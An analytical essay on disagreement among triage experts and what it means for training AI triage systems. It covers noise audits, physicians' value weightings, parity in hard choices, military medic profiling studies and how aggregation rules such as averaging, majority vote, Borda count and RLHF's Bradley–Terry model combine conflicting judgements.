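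Responders seem to differ in how much they think about supplies. In *Qualitative Analysis of Surveyed Emergency Responders*, Klein, Burkle and colleagues (2016) asked 403 people to rank six factors in triage decisions. Supplies ranked in the top four for 25% of those who had never done disaster triage, 39% of those who had done it but had never placed a living patient in the expectant category, and 62% of the 47 who had placed one there. The experienced responders may have pictured a worse shortage or given the same shortage more weight. Klein and colleagues did not ask which, and their respondents were volunteers who may not be typical.

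An AI's instructions should therefore state the available resources separately from the trade-off. If a developer copies a trade-off ratio of 10 from a well-supplied city, the AI will keep acting as if ambulances were plentiful even when they run out.

### The cost ratio implied by official limits

Official limits on under-triage and over-triage also imply how much worse one error is than the other, even if nobody states it. The American College of Surgeons recommended that hospitals without a major trauma centre transfer 95% of patients with moderate or severe injuries to one, even if up to 50% of all patients transferred had only minor injuries (Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues, 2012, *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*).

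Suppose that 100 of 1,000 injured patients have serious injuries. A hospital exactly at both limits transfers 95 of them, along with 95 patients who have minor injuries, and misses 5. To catch one more of those 5, it would have to lower its threshold and transfer more patients with minor injuries. The number of extra transfers depends on how well its doctors can tell the two groups apart.

A common assumption is that apparent injury severity follows a bell curve with the same spread in each group. Under that assumption, the two limits determine how far apart the curves are. At the hospital's threshold, the curve for serious injuries is about 0.57 times as high as the curve for minor ones. Patients with minor injuries are also nine times as common, so the hospital would have to transfer about 9/0.57, or 16, more of them to catch one more serious injury. If planners think this threshold is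 right, they are treating a missed serious injury as about 16 times as bad as an unnecessary transfer. The corresponding decision threshold is 1/17, or about 0.06.

The cost ratio implied by the limits depends on how many patients have serious injuries. It is about 22 if 2% do and about 9 if 30% do. If that share differs between two regions, a developer who gives an AI the same limits in both could be specifying different values in each.

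### What doctors' thresholds measure

Mohan and colleagues gave 168 American emergency physicians 30 written trauma cases, half of which met the guidelines for transfer. They measured each physician's ability to recognise these cases separately from their threshold for transfer, which is how severe an injury had to seem before they transferred the patient. Both varied substantially between physicians. The typical physician promptly transferred only 20% of the patients who met the guidelines.

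Other explanations fit this low figure better than the idea that the physicians cared little about missed injuries. In about half of the missed cases, they recognised that the patient qualified but delayed the transfer to get more scans. Some wrote that they resented guidelines or disliked giving up control of a patient. Physicians at hospitals without ties to a trauma centre had higher thresholds, and the researchers suggest that these hospitals may discourage transfers to avoid losing revenue. An AI trained to match the physicians' choices could learn to protect hospital revenue, even though no one would have chosen that objective.

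An earlier analysis of Pennsylvania hospitals, cited in the study, estimated that meeting the official limits by changing thresholds alone would require five times as many transfers. Physicians who are poor at recognising serious injuries need better training, and a higher cost ratio would mostly make them transfer more people unnecessarily.

A newer study casts doubt on whether a threshold measured on test cases applies to real work. Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' choices in an online simulation with the records of patients they had treated (*Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*). The physicians transferred 37% of patients with minor injuries in the simulation, but only about 3% at work.

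We would expect part of this gap even if the cost ratio were constant. Half of the simulated trauma patients had severe injuries, compared with fewer than 2% of the injured patients the typical physician saw at work. When severe injuries are rare, fewer patients have a high enough chance of one to cross the threshold.

The physicians with the highest thresholds in the simulation were not reliably the ones with the highest thresholds at work, and prevalence doesn't explain why. The correlation was only 0.22, and with 38 physicians the data were compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to a moderate positive one. The simulation also removed much of the effort of arranging a transfer, which may discourage some physicians more than others.

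### Similar predictions and different treatment

In the Canadian study *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients*, Dahine, Mardini and Jayaraman (2016) showed five cases based on real patients to 21 intensive care specialists and 22 internists, who look after patients on general wards. They asked the doctors for both predictions and treatment choices.

Doctors within each specialty disagreed widely about who would survive, with kappas between 0.09 and 0.22. The wording of the question inflated this somewhat. Doctors were supposed to answer "yes" only if they were more than 70% certain, so two who put the chance at 65% and 75% would have given opposite answers. Many predictions were also wrong. Intensive care specialists were right about whether patients would survive intensive care 61% of the time, and internists 53%.

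On average, however, the two specialties made almost the same predictions, expecting survival to the end of intensive care in 48% and 49% of their answers. Yet internists chose a level of care without resuscitation in 46.9% of their answers, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. This gap is some of the best evidence that doctors weigh outcomes differently, since a difference in average predictions can't explain it.

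It is still weak evidence about triage. The two groups were about equally willing to admit the patients to intensive care (77% and 74%), so they differed over how aggressively to treat, but not clearly over who should get a bed. Groups with equal average predictions can also differ in their predictions about individual patients, and five cases are too few to rule that out.

### The noise audit

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein proposed another way to divide disagreement in their book *Noise* (2021). In a noise audit, many people judge the same cases, and researchers separate the unwanted variation into three parts:

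- Level noise is the difference between people's average judgements. One nurse may rate all patients as more urgent than her colleagues do.
- Pattern noise is a person's stable reaction to particular cases. A nurse may be no stricter than others overall but always give chest pain a higher priority.
- Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times, perhaps because of tiredness or mood.

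If each is measured as a standard deviation, their squares add up to the total:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Researchers can estimate level noise when each person rates each case once, but they can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise that way. If a nurse rates one chest pain patient unusually high, she may always do so or may have done so only that morning. Researchers have to show her the case again to find out.

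In *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system* (Henning, Lydersen and Døllner, 2016), 19 Norwegian nurses sorted 20 written cases of sick children into four levels of urgency, and 12 of them sorted the cases again nine months later. Differences between the children accounted for a variance of 0.627, differences between the nurses' averages (level noise) for 0.002, and everything else for 0.139. Level noise was therefore only about 1.5% of the total noise. The other 98.5% combines pattern and occasion noise, which the published analysis did not separate, although 12 nurses had repeated the cases.

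The nurses showed so little level noise that they can hardly have weighed missed emergencies against false alarms very differently. A nurse who worried more about missed emergencies would have rated patients as more urgent in general. Their accuracy varied more, from 67% to 100% agreement with the researchers' answers, which looks more like error than a difference in values. But the protocol was detailed and left little room for personal trade-offs. Physicians who decided on transfers in the American studies had more freedom, and their thresholds varied much more.

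### How often people disagree with themselves

A German study lets us estimate occasion noise. In *Single-rater reliability of a three-dimensional instrument for decision-making in tertiary triage*, Bushuven, Bentele and colleagues (2023) asked intensive care doctors to rate invented patients on a four-point scale for each of three predictions. Three of the patients appeared twice with small changes, such as a retired bus driver becoming a retired bricklayer.

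| Prediction | Kappa, same doctor | Kappa, different doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.50 to 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Ability to make their own decisions afterwards | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 0.28 to 0.74 | 0.33 |

Each same-doctor kappa covers a single patient, so the "chance" agreement in the formula is roughly how often two different doctors would agree about that patient. Subtracting kappa from 1 therefore gives how often a doctor changed their own rating, as a share of how often two different doctors would disagree. For survival, this share is 43% to 50%. For example, if two different doctors would disagree about a patient 60% of the time, the same doctor would have changed the rating 26% to 30% of the time.

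By this measure, nearly half of the disagreement about survival was occasion noise, and the rest came from stable differences between doctors. Occasion noise made up about a third of the disagreement about patients' ability to make their own decisions, and between 26% and 72% of the disagreement about length of stay. These figures rest on three patients and a few dozen doctors. They may be too low, because the repeats came in the same survey and some doctors probably remembered their first answer.

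Data from other studies are broadly consistent with this. In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, trainees changed their category in 26% of repeated cases, though nearly always by only one level. The kappa between trainees was just under 0.3. If chance alone would produce about 30% agreement, two trainees would have disagreed on roughly half of the cases, so changes of mind would again be about half as common as disagreements between people.

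Fernandes, Wuerz and colleagues (1999), in *How reliable is emergency department triage?*, found that only 4 of 12 nurses repeated their ratings of all five patients when they saw them again within six weeks. Even if each nurse had an 80% chance of repeating each rating, only about a third would repeat all five. Consistency was poorer in *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones*, where kappa between repeated ratings was 0.33 for nurses and 0.18 for nursing students. The paper suggests that its written cases may have left out important details, so that raters interpreted the same case differently each time.

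A noise audit separates stable disagreement from unstable disagreement, but not disagreement about facts from disagreement about values. A doctor who always gives older patients lower priority may think they are less likely to survive, or that saving them matters less because they have fewer years left. Occasion noise can affect value judgments as well as factual ones. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that people's answers to the same choices about who should receive a kidney were unstable across ten sessions over two weeks.

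### Structured questions in intensive care

In a São Paulo study, *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, nine senior physicians read 40 cases based on real patients whose doctors had requested an intensive care bed. They gave each patient an intuitive priority from 1 (unstable and in need of treatment available only in intensive care) to 4 (too well or too close to death to benefit). They also answered four questions, and a program used their answers to calculate a priority, which the physicians did not see.

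| Question | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the patient need active treatment, such as a ventilator, or only monitoring? | 0.77 |
| How serious are the patient's existing illnesses? | 0.74 |
| How independent was the patient before this illness? | 0.84 |
| Is the patient likely to survive, and if so, with severe disability? | 0.52 |

Agreement on the priorities, measured by kappa, rose from 0.51 to 0.61. The typical pair of physicians chose the same priority for 49% of patients when they used intuition and for 64% when the program combined their answers. Disagreement therefore fell from 51% to 36%, or by about 30%.

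The program applied one rule to every physician's answers, which removed differences in how they weighed the facts or understood the four priorities. The remaining disagreement must come from different answers to the questions. This suggests that roughly 30% of the original disagreement was about how to combine the facts and 70% about the facts themselves, including mistakes in reading the case. The split is approximate because the program weighted the questions differently than the physicians did intuitively.

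The program gave little weight to the patient's prognosis, the question that most divided the physicians. Their answer to it changed the result only for some patients with advanced disease, who moved between priorities 3 and 4. The physicians still disagreed about who would survive, but the program mostly kept that disagreement from affecting the priorities. A version that gave prognosis more weight would probably have produced less agreement.

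The same physicians also said whether each patient should be admitted if beds were available, and whether they would give the patient the last bed.

| Priority from the program | Admit if beds are available | Give the last bed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 61.2% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 16.8% |

Two physicians with the same predictions and values would disagree about at least half of the priority 4 patients if one assumed that beds were available and the other assumed that only one bed was left. Assumptions about scarcity can therefore cause a great deal of disagreement when a case description doesn't mention resources. They may also explain some of the fall in agreement when raters using SALT imagined more victims.

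### What remains unexplained

Inconsistency is the only source with a reasonably direct estimate. It accounted for 43% to 50% of the disagreement about survival in the German study. That share can include day-to-day changes in a doctor's predictions as well as errors in applying a rule. The rest of the disagreement is stable, but nobody has measured how much of it comes from different predictions and how much from different values.

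The 30% from São Paulo can't be used to estimate how much of the disagreement is about values, because it includes misunderstandings of the priority categories and some inconsistency. It also concerns final priorities, whereas the German figure concerns predictions. Researchers have measured how much doctors' answers change when they are told about a shortage, but not how often doctors make different assumptions about scarcity when they are told nothing about it.

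Data used to evaluate AI have the same gap. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed physicians' judgements of whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in about 23% of cases, but the criterion being applied explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. The rest could reflect values, facts or carelessness. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined two sets of test questions and found that noise in the human answers was often large enough to significantly change the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT.

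To properly separate disagreements about facts, disagreements about values, and errors in triage, researchers would have to tell raters what resources are available, ask for a probability as well as a priority for each patient, and repeat the cases some weeks later. Fernandes and colleagues came close in 1999 by repeating their cases and asking for the probability that each patient would be admitted to hospital. But they used only five cases, and only 19 people completed both rounds. Admission is also an imperfect measure of urgency, because many patients who need it are not emergencies.

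## Do experts have determinate values for an AI to learn?

Medics who agree about the facts and make no mistakes can still assign different priorities because they weigh the outcomes differently. An AI can learn those weights only if the medics have them. The evidence suggests that people have settled answers to lopsided choices but only leanings on close ones. Most of this evidence comes from members of the public, since researchers have rarely asked clinicians the same question about values twice.

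### Agreement between people and determinacy within one person

Two people can disagree even if each has definite values. The online post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) argues that humans are not aligned with each other at any level above the individual. An AI that advises a platoon, for instance, would serve a lieutenant, sergeants and soldiers with different careers and appetites for risk. The post treats this problem as ending at the individual level. But as one reader replied, a single person's values often conflict too, and what people think they ought to value can differ from what they do value.

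Asking the same question repeatedly can separate the two problems. In the larger of two experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 82 people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice per session, for up to ten sessions. In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited longer and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years and could work more hours afterwards. The answers split 53% to 47%, but each participant gave their own more common answer 86% of the time on average.

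These figures and their spread imply that two people would disagree about this pair half the time, while one person asked twice would change their answer about 20% of the time. Roughly 60% of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences between people. An AI trained on the pooled answers would learn that the two options are almost equally likely to be chosen, although most individual participants clearly favored one option or the other. On three pairs designed to be easy, nearly all participants gave the same answer, and they repeated their own answers at least 99% of the time.

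### One best answer

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question has no answer. People who argue about triage give reasons and sometimes change their minds, which would make little sense if there were nothing to get right. Some past rules also look more like mistakes than different ways of weighing values. For example, Alabama's 2010 ventilator guidelines allegedly discriminated against people with intellectual disabilities, and few people would now defend such a rule as one reasonable option among several.

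The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and others proposed a framework for distributing vaccines that treated premature deaths as especially urgent to prevent, because people who die young lose the chance to realise their goals. *Combatting Covid-19* calls the proposal "gratuitously and unethically selective". If that is right, an AI that learned from experts who favour the young would learn a moral error, however many experts shared it.

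But Emanuel's side could say the same about its critics. A developer who believes there is a best answer still has to work out which experts have found it, and patient outcomes won't show which ones have. The belief does, however, give the developer a reason to examine the experts' arguments instead of counting how many hold each view.

### Several reasonable weightings

Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Emanuel set out the best-known case for combining values in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009). They considered eight principles and argued that none is enough alone. The table gives an objection to relying on each.

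| Principle | Objection to using it alone |
|---|---|
| Lottery | A patient who will almost certainly die gets the same chance as one who would recover |
| Waiting list | It favours well-off people and invites corruption |
| Sickest first | It ignores prognosis, and people who may be even worse off later |
| Youngest first | It ignores prognosis and puts a newborn ahead of a 20-year-old |
| Most lives saved | It ignores how badly off each person is |
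| Best prognosis | It gives no extra weight to people who have had few years of life so far |
| Instrumental value | Somebody has to decide whose work counts, and can abuse that power |
| Reciprocity | It rewards past service, whatever the present need |

In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Persad and his co-authors reject waiting lists and treating the sickest first as unjustifiable, but consider most of the other allocation principles fair. They combine several in a "complete lives system", which favours adolescents and young adults over both infants and older people.

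A list of sound principles doesn't determine how much each should count. *Beyond Individual Triage*, which concerns how to divide ventilators between regions, argues that saving the most lives should take some precedence, but it accepts "reasonable disagreement" about the exact weight and leaves that to social and political discussion. *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes an algorithm with some principles that apply in every country and optional ones that depend on how much weight a country gives to particular values. An AI could similarly have fixed constraints and a few settings that the responsible authority chooses.

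Many decisions would remain determinate even if the weights were not. Suppose a missed emergency could reasonably be considered anywhere from 3 to 20 times as bad as an unnecessary red tag. The decision threshold would then lie between about 5% and 25%. Every reasonable medic would give priority to a casualty with a 40% chance of needing urgent care, and none would give it to one with a 2% chance. Differences in values could lead them to disagree only about casualties between the two thresholds. A developer can train an AI to give a single answer outside that range without settling the exact ratio.

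But people also disagree about which weightings are reasonable. Persad and his co-authors rule out sickest first, although most field protocols use something close to it. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that a 2020 framework by Emanuel and others includes priority for the worst off among its four values. "Worst off" could mean the sickest patients or those who would die youngest, so two hospitals could adopt the framework and still rank the same patients differently.

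### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang 2025), a workshop draft, applies the idea to AI. Her case rests on the small-improvement argument, which can be illustrated with two casualties.

One surgical team is free. Ana will survive either way, but she will lose both hands unless the team operates now. Ben is bleeding internally, and an immediate operation would raise his chance of survival from 80% to 90%.

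1. A medic considers both cases carefully and judges that neither operation is better than the other.
2. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one of them would settle the matter, just as a gram tips a balanced scale.
3. Now suppose the operation would raise Ben's chance to 91% instead. The case for treating Ben has improved, but the medic still doesn't judge it better to treat him first.
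4. The two operations were therefore not equal to begin with.

Chang argues that the operations are comparable. If they were not, reason could not guide the choice between them, yet people make such choices rationally all the time. She concludes that there must be a fourth relation, parity, besides better, worse and equal. Options are on a par when each is better in some respect, they differ greatly in kind, and they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

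One could object that the medic doesn't know which operation is better. Chang replies with an example in which ignorance seems impossible. Someone tasting two teas knows how each tastes to them, yet may find neither tastier, even after one is slightly improved. The example is persuasive for tea, but medics always lack some information, so it is hard to tell whether a real triage case involves parity or ignorance.

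Another reply is that "better" is vague. The medic may consider two hands worth somewhere between 5 and 15 percentage points of survival, with no exact figure, so gains of 10 and 11 points both fall inside the range. Chang answers that vagueness can be settled by arbitrary choice, as when we harmlessly stipulate whether an ambiguous picture shows a bus, but that it would be wrong to toss a coin over whether a child goes into foster care.

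Triage is an awkward case for this answer because New York's ventilator rule uses a lottery. One could reply that a lottery treats patients fairly by giving each a chance, which would be a reason to use one even when their claims are on a par. Chang also allows coin tosses when there is an outside reason for them, such as the need to decide quickly in a disaster.

### Chang's proposal for AI

Most AI systems that rank options can only put one ahead of another or declare a tie. Chang wants systems that can also report that two options are on a par and pass the choice to people, who can respond in two ways:

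- They can commit. A triage committee might decide that preserving people's ability to use their bodies matters especially to its service. The system then makes the smallest change to its weights that puts Ana ahead of Ben while keeping all its other rankings, and uses the new weights from then on.
- They can drift, which means choosing Ana for good reasons but without endorsing any general priority. The system records the choice and continues to treat similar pairs as hard.

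In Chang's view, the AI can't replace the committee's commitment with a prediction of it, even a perfect one, because a real commitment adds value to the chosen option. She also thinks the design could work even if something other than parity explains hard choices. A developer who doubts the philosophy might still want an AI that can tell a close call from a tie.

An ambulance crew has no time to convene a committee, so people would have to make most of these commitments beforehand, on practice cases. A deeper worry is that Ben could reasonably ask why a committee's commitment should weaken his claim to treatment. Chang's examples include people choosing a partner and a firm choosing an employee, and in those cases a commitment can plausibly make one option better for the person or firm that makes it.

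### Preferences constructed by the question

Psychologists have long argued that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks for them. If so, a medic asked to weigh hands against survival works out an answer from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling a stored exchange rate. A different question might have produced a different answer.

The best evidence again comes from choices about which patient should get a kidney. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices each. Each patient had eight features, such as years of life to be gained, alcohol use and past violent crimes. Participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They were least consistent on pairs that involved many trade-offs.

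The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the less a person's models agreed. Random slips would reduce agreement by about the same amount whatever the gap, so some people's way of deciding was probably changing. Some came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out what they cared about or because they were bored. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should then match the earlier preference, the later one or neither. Choices alone can't answer this question, because reflection and boredom can produce the same choices.

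Interviews help explain the instability. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), twenty people explained how they chose who should receive a kidney. Their procedures varied, and they used shortcuts to simplify the decisions. Someone who uses different shortcuts on different days may give different answers even if their values haven't changed.

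Even so, participants in these studies gave their usual answer to most hard pairs and almost always did so on easy ones, so those preferences must have existed in some form before the question was asked.

### What each view predicts

The four views make different predictions about what happens when people discuss a case, judge it again or see it described differently.

| View | After discussion | On a retest | With new wording |
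|---|---|---|---|
| One best answer | People converge as they find mistakes | Careful people are consistent | Only careless people change |
| Several reasonable weightings | Indefensible views disappear, but others remain | Each person is consistent | Little change |
| Parity | Groups may commit to different options | Answers to hard cases vary until people commit | Little change, though people may choose either option |
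| Constructed preferences | Groups settle on whatever the discussion made prominent | Answers to hard cases vary | Often a large change |

The retests fit parity and constructed preferences, but they don't exclude the other views. If people had exact weights and made small random errors, those errors would also change their choices most often in close cases. For a sharper test, researchers could ask medics about Ana and Ben many times, varying the increase in Ben's chance of survival from 5 to 20 percentage points. If medics have exact weights and make random errors, the share who choose Ben should rise fastest near their point of indifference. If the options are on a par over some range, the share should hardly change within that range.

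There seems to be no direct evidence on whether discussion leads experts to a single best answer or shapes their preferences. The panel behind the Lerner criteria reached agreement, but its members may have compromised without changing their views. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask people their views privately before and after discussion, in several separate groups. Agreement across all the groups would support a single best answer, but if each group became unanimous about something different, the discussion had probably shaped their preferences.

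Changing the description changes people's answers, but that doesn't always mean their values are unstable. In an experiment in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, members of the public rated every allocation principle lower when resources were scarce. Support for first come, first served fell by 0.97 standard deviations, and support for treating the most serious cases first fell by 0.62. Scarcity is a relevant fact, so participants may have applied the same values to a different situation. To test whether people construct their values when asked, an experiment would have to hold the facts constant and change only the words.

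### Measuring medics' attributes

In the Moment, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, has tried to measure how individual medics decide when experts disagree. DARPA planned to give trusted decision-makers and algorithms the same difficult scenarios and compare their responses (DARPA, 2022). The researchers describe people by decision-maker attributes, such as how much weight they give to saving the most lives. They chose these attributes partly through interviews with triage experts, according to *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024).

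*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies. Participants played a combat medic and answered questions designed to bring out a particular attribute. A typical question showed two casualties and five possible actions. In the first study, ten participants, some of them laypeople, answered 28 questions and fell into clusters by their willingness to deny care, their concern for quality of life and their concern for the mission. With so few people, clusters might appear by chance. The second study had 32 participants, including military medics, nurses and emergency physicians, and measured how much weight they gave to the number of lives saved and to quality of life.

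Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. The second study used about 12 per attribute, and the third used scenarios with only six. If a medic chooses the action that saves more lives in four of six cases, their long-run rate of choosing it could plausibly be anything from 22% to 96%. If they choose it in 27 of 40 cases, the range narrows to about 51% to 81%.

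To learn more from a few answers, the researchers later compared each person with a larger group who had also answered simpler trade-off questions. If people who strongly favour saving the most lives usually choose a certain action and others rarely do, choosing it is good evidence that someone has that preference. The studies mainly tested whether participants trusted decision-makers with profiles like their own. They did not in the second study. In the third they did for number of lives, but for quality of life the link appeared only after the researchers rescored the same data, so it needs to be confirmed with new participants.

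McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 American military medical staff, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed 64. They measured four attributes:

- merit focus: how much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation affects their priority
- affiliation focus: how much the medic favours patients close to their own unit
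- personal safety: how much the medic puts their own safety first
- search or stay: whether the medic tends to look for more casualties or keep treating those already found.

These profiles did predict how medics behaved in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties, the tags they used and whom they evacuated. But McVay and colleagues do not report how strong the effects were. The attributes therefore carry over to some extent, but we don't know whether a medic's own profile would let an AI predict their next choice much better than the average medic's profile would.

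Consistent answers in a test may show how a physician responds to the test rather than a value that governs their work in real emergencies. Mohan and colleagues found that physicians responded consistently to similar simulated cases, with a reliability of 0.80 for minor injuries and 0.86 for severe ones, where 1 is perfect. Yet the physicians' thresholds for transferring patients in the simulation did not clearly match their thresholds at work. Their ability to recognise severe injuries did carry over moderately among those who saw at least ten such patients a year (a correlation of 0.46).

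In the Moment also assumes much of the stability it would need to demonstrate. Cohn and colleagues define an attribute as a lasting trait that underlies changing behaviour. If a medic first treats the most survivable patients and later the most critical, the researchers count this as one value applied in new circumstances. That may be correct, but the same reasoning could explain away real inconsistency. Asking the same medics about the same cases some weeks later would help to distinguish a stable value from inconsistency.

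Having an AI copy these profiles poses another problem. To preserve how a person adapts, the researchers represent each attribute as a spread of responses, but some of that spread is probably noise. If a medic chooses the option that saves the most lives in 70% of cases and chooses differently only when tired, an AI that matched the whole distribution would reproduce the effects of tiredness.

British researchers have since used the method with military medics in Colchester and Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, describes the October 2025 trial, which measured merit focus, affiliation focus and the weight given to quality and quantity of life. Dstl was still analysing the results when it announced the trial in March 2026.

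### The Human Values Project

In *The Human Values Project* (2025), Isaac Kohane, a biomedical researcher at Harvard, calls for an international effort to record how professionals and laypeople decide in many clinical situations, with triage as the motivating example. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025), the project aims to test language models in settings such as rural India and cities in China and the United States. It would document how well the models match each community's decisions and whether developers can adjust the models to local clinical values.

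Such a record could show which values people share across countries and which vary. It could also show whether doctors' priorities differ from their patients'. A developer who consulted only doctors would miss any difference.

But a description of how people choose does not justify their choices. Navarick and Moreno (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, asked 431 college students to imagine deciding which of two shooting victims an emergency department should save. The patients differed in characteristics such as sex or whether one was the student's cousin, and the hospital setting did not reliably prevent bias. An AI given accurate data about people's choices could learn to favour the decision-maker's relatives. The developer would need a further reason to remove that pattern while keeping, say, a preference for patients who are more likely to survive.

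Kohane's plan to collect "normative" decisions as well as descriptive ones partly meets the objection. A student who would save a cousin may agree that a hospital should not favor the cousin. Asking what a hospital should do would therefore filter out some choices that people can't defend. But the answers would still be opinions, and a community could sincerely endorse a rule that wrongs some of its members.

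Even good human conduct may be the wrong model for an AI. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies in which people sometimes judge humans and AI systems differently. Someone might forgive a medic who treats a wounded friend first but object to software that prioritizes its owner's friends.

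## What objective results from combining experts who disagree?

A developer who models an AI on human experts still has to combine many judgements into one objective. The method of combining them, called the aggregation rule, can affect the outcome as much as the experts do. The same five medics can put one casualty first under a majority vote and another first under a points system, and some rules assign a priority that none of the experts chose. The usual way of training language models on human preferences also includes an aggregation rule, although developers seldom choose it deliberately. The medics and casualties in the examples below are invented.

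### Averaging

Ten medics tag a man who has walked out of a burning house, coughing. Five tag him red because smoke may have injured his airway, and five tag him green because he can walk. If a developer codes red as 3, yellow as 2 and green as 1, the average is 2, or yellow, which no medic chose. A yellow tag would make him wait several hours, which is too long if his airway is swelling, and would wrongly put him ahead of others if he only has a cough. A model trained to predict these numbers with a squared-error loss will also predict 2, because the mean minimises that loss.

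Averaging works better for estimates of a fact. If one doctor puts a patient's chance of survival at 60% and another at 30%, then 45% is usually a better guess than one of their figures picked at random, because their errors partly cancel. Neither doctor believes the chance is 45%, but researchers can check whether about 45% of such patients survive.

When experts' numbers express values, the result of averaging them depends on the scale. Suppose one medic considers a missed emergency 3 times as bad as an unnecessary red tag, and another considers it 19 times as bad. The average ratio is 11, which justifies a red tag when the chance of needing urgent care is above about 8%. But the medics' own thresholds are 25% and 5%, which average 15%. A casualty with a 10% chance of needing urgent care therefore gets priority if the ratios are averaged but not if the thresholds are, though both methods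 weight the medics equally.

### Majority vote

A majority vote always picks a label that somebody chose, but it can fail to produce a ranking. Three medics rank casualties X, Y and Z for the next ambulance:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Medic 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Medic 3 | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three medics put patient X ahead of Y, two put Y ahead of Z, and two put Z ahead of X. Each medic's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide which patient gets the ambulance. If the team first chooses between X and Y and then compares the winner with Z, Z gets it. If the team starts with Y and Z, X does.

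Majority labels also don't show how close the vote was. If three of five medics tag a woman green and two tag her red, a model trained on the majority label gets the same "green" as if all five had agreed.

### Borda count

The Borda count gives each casualty points for their position in each expert's ranking. With three casualties, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. The totals always produce a ranking, apart from ties, but adding another casualty can reverse the order of the others.

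Carla has a head injury and David has burns. Three of five medics put Carla first and two put David first, so Carla wins by 3 points to 2. Then a crew finds Erin, who has burns like David's but slightly milder. All five medics rank her just below David:

| | Ranking | Carla | David | Erin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medics | Carla, David, Erin | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two medics | David, Erin, Carla | 0 | 4 | 2 |
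| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

David now wins, although nobody has changed how they rank him against Carla. He gains points for ranking above Erin, whom nobody would have treated first.

The rule also rewards experts who misreport their rankings. If two of Carla's three supporters falsely rank Erin above David, David drops to 5 points and Carla wins with 6.

### Voting on reasons or on verdicts

Experts can vote on the final tag, or they can vote on the questions that determine it and then apply a rule to the answers. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose three medics must decide whether to tag a trapped man expectant. All accept the rule that he is expectant if his chance of survival is below 10% and freeing him would take a crew that others need.

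| | Chance below 10%? | Crew needed elsewhere? | Expectant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medic 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Medic 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By majority vote, the experts accept the rule and each of its two conditions but reject the conclusion that follows. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. So a committee that publishes its rule and majority findings could contradict its own verdicts, even if every member reasons correctly.

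Neither voting on the questions nor voting on the verdict is always more accurate. Suppose each medic answers each question correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the man meets both conditions, a vote on the questions tags him expectant 61% of the time and a vote on the verdict 49%. If he meets only one, a vote on the questions wrongly tags him expectant 17% of the time and a vote on the verdict 11%. A service that most fears abandoning people who could live has some reason to vote on verdicts.

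Training an AI on experts' final triage tags combines their verdicts but not the reasons behind them. To combine the reasons, a developer can collect the experts' answers to separate questions and then apply a written rule to those answers. The developer can then check the factual answers against patient outcomes.

### The Borda count inside preference learning

Developers often train language models on comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts such choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores s(a) and s(b) into a prediction:

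probability that a beats b = 1 / (1 + e^(s(b) − s(a)))

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator has a 50% chance of choosing either of two options with equal scores, and about a 73% chance of choosing one that scores a point higher than the other. The formula assumes that each option has one true score and that annotators depart from it only through random noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when choices also depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects the annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. This could be who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. In triage, it could be the protocol a medic trained on or how many ambulances the medic assumed were available.

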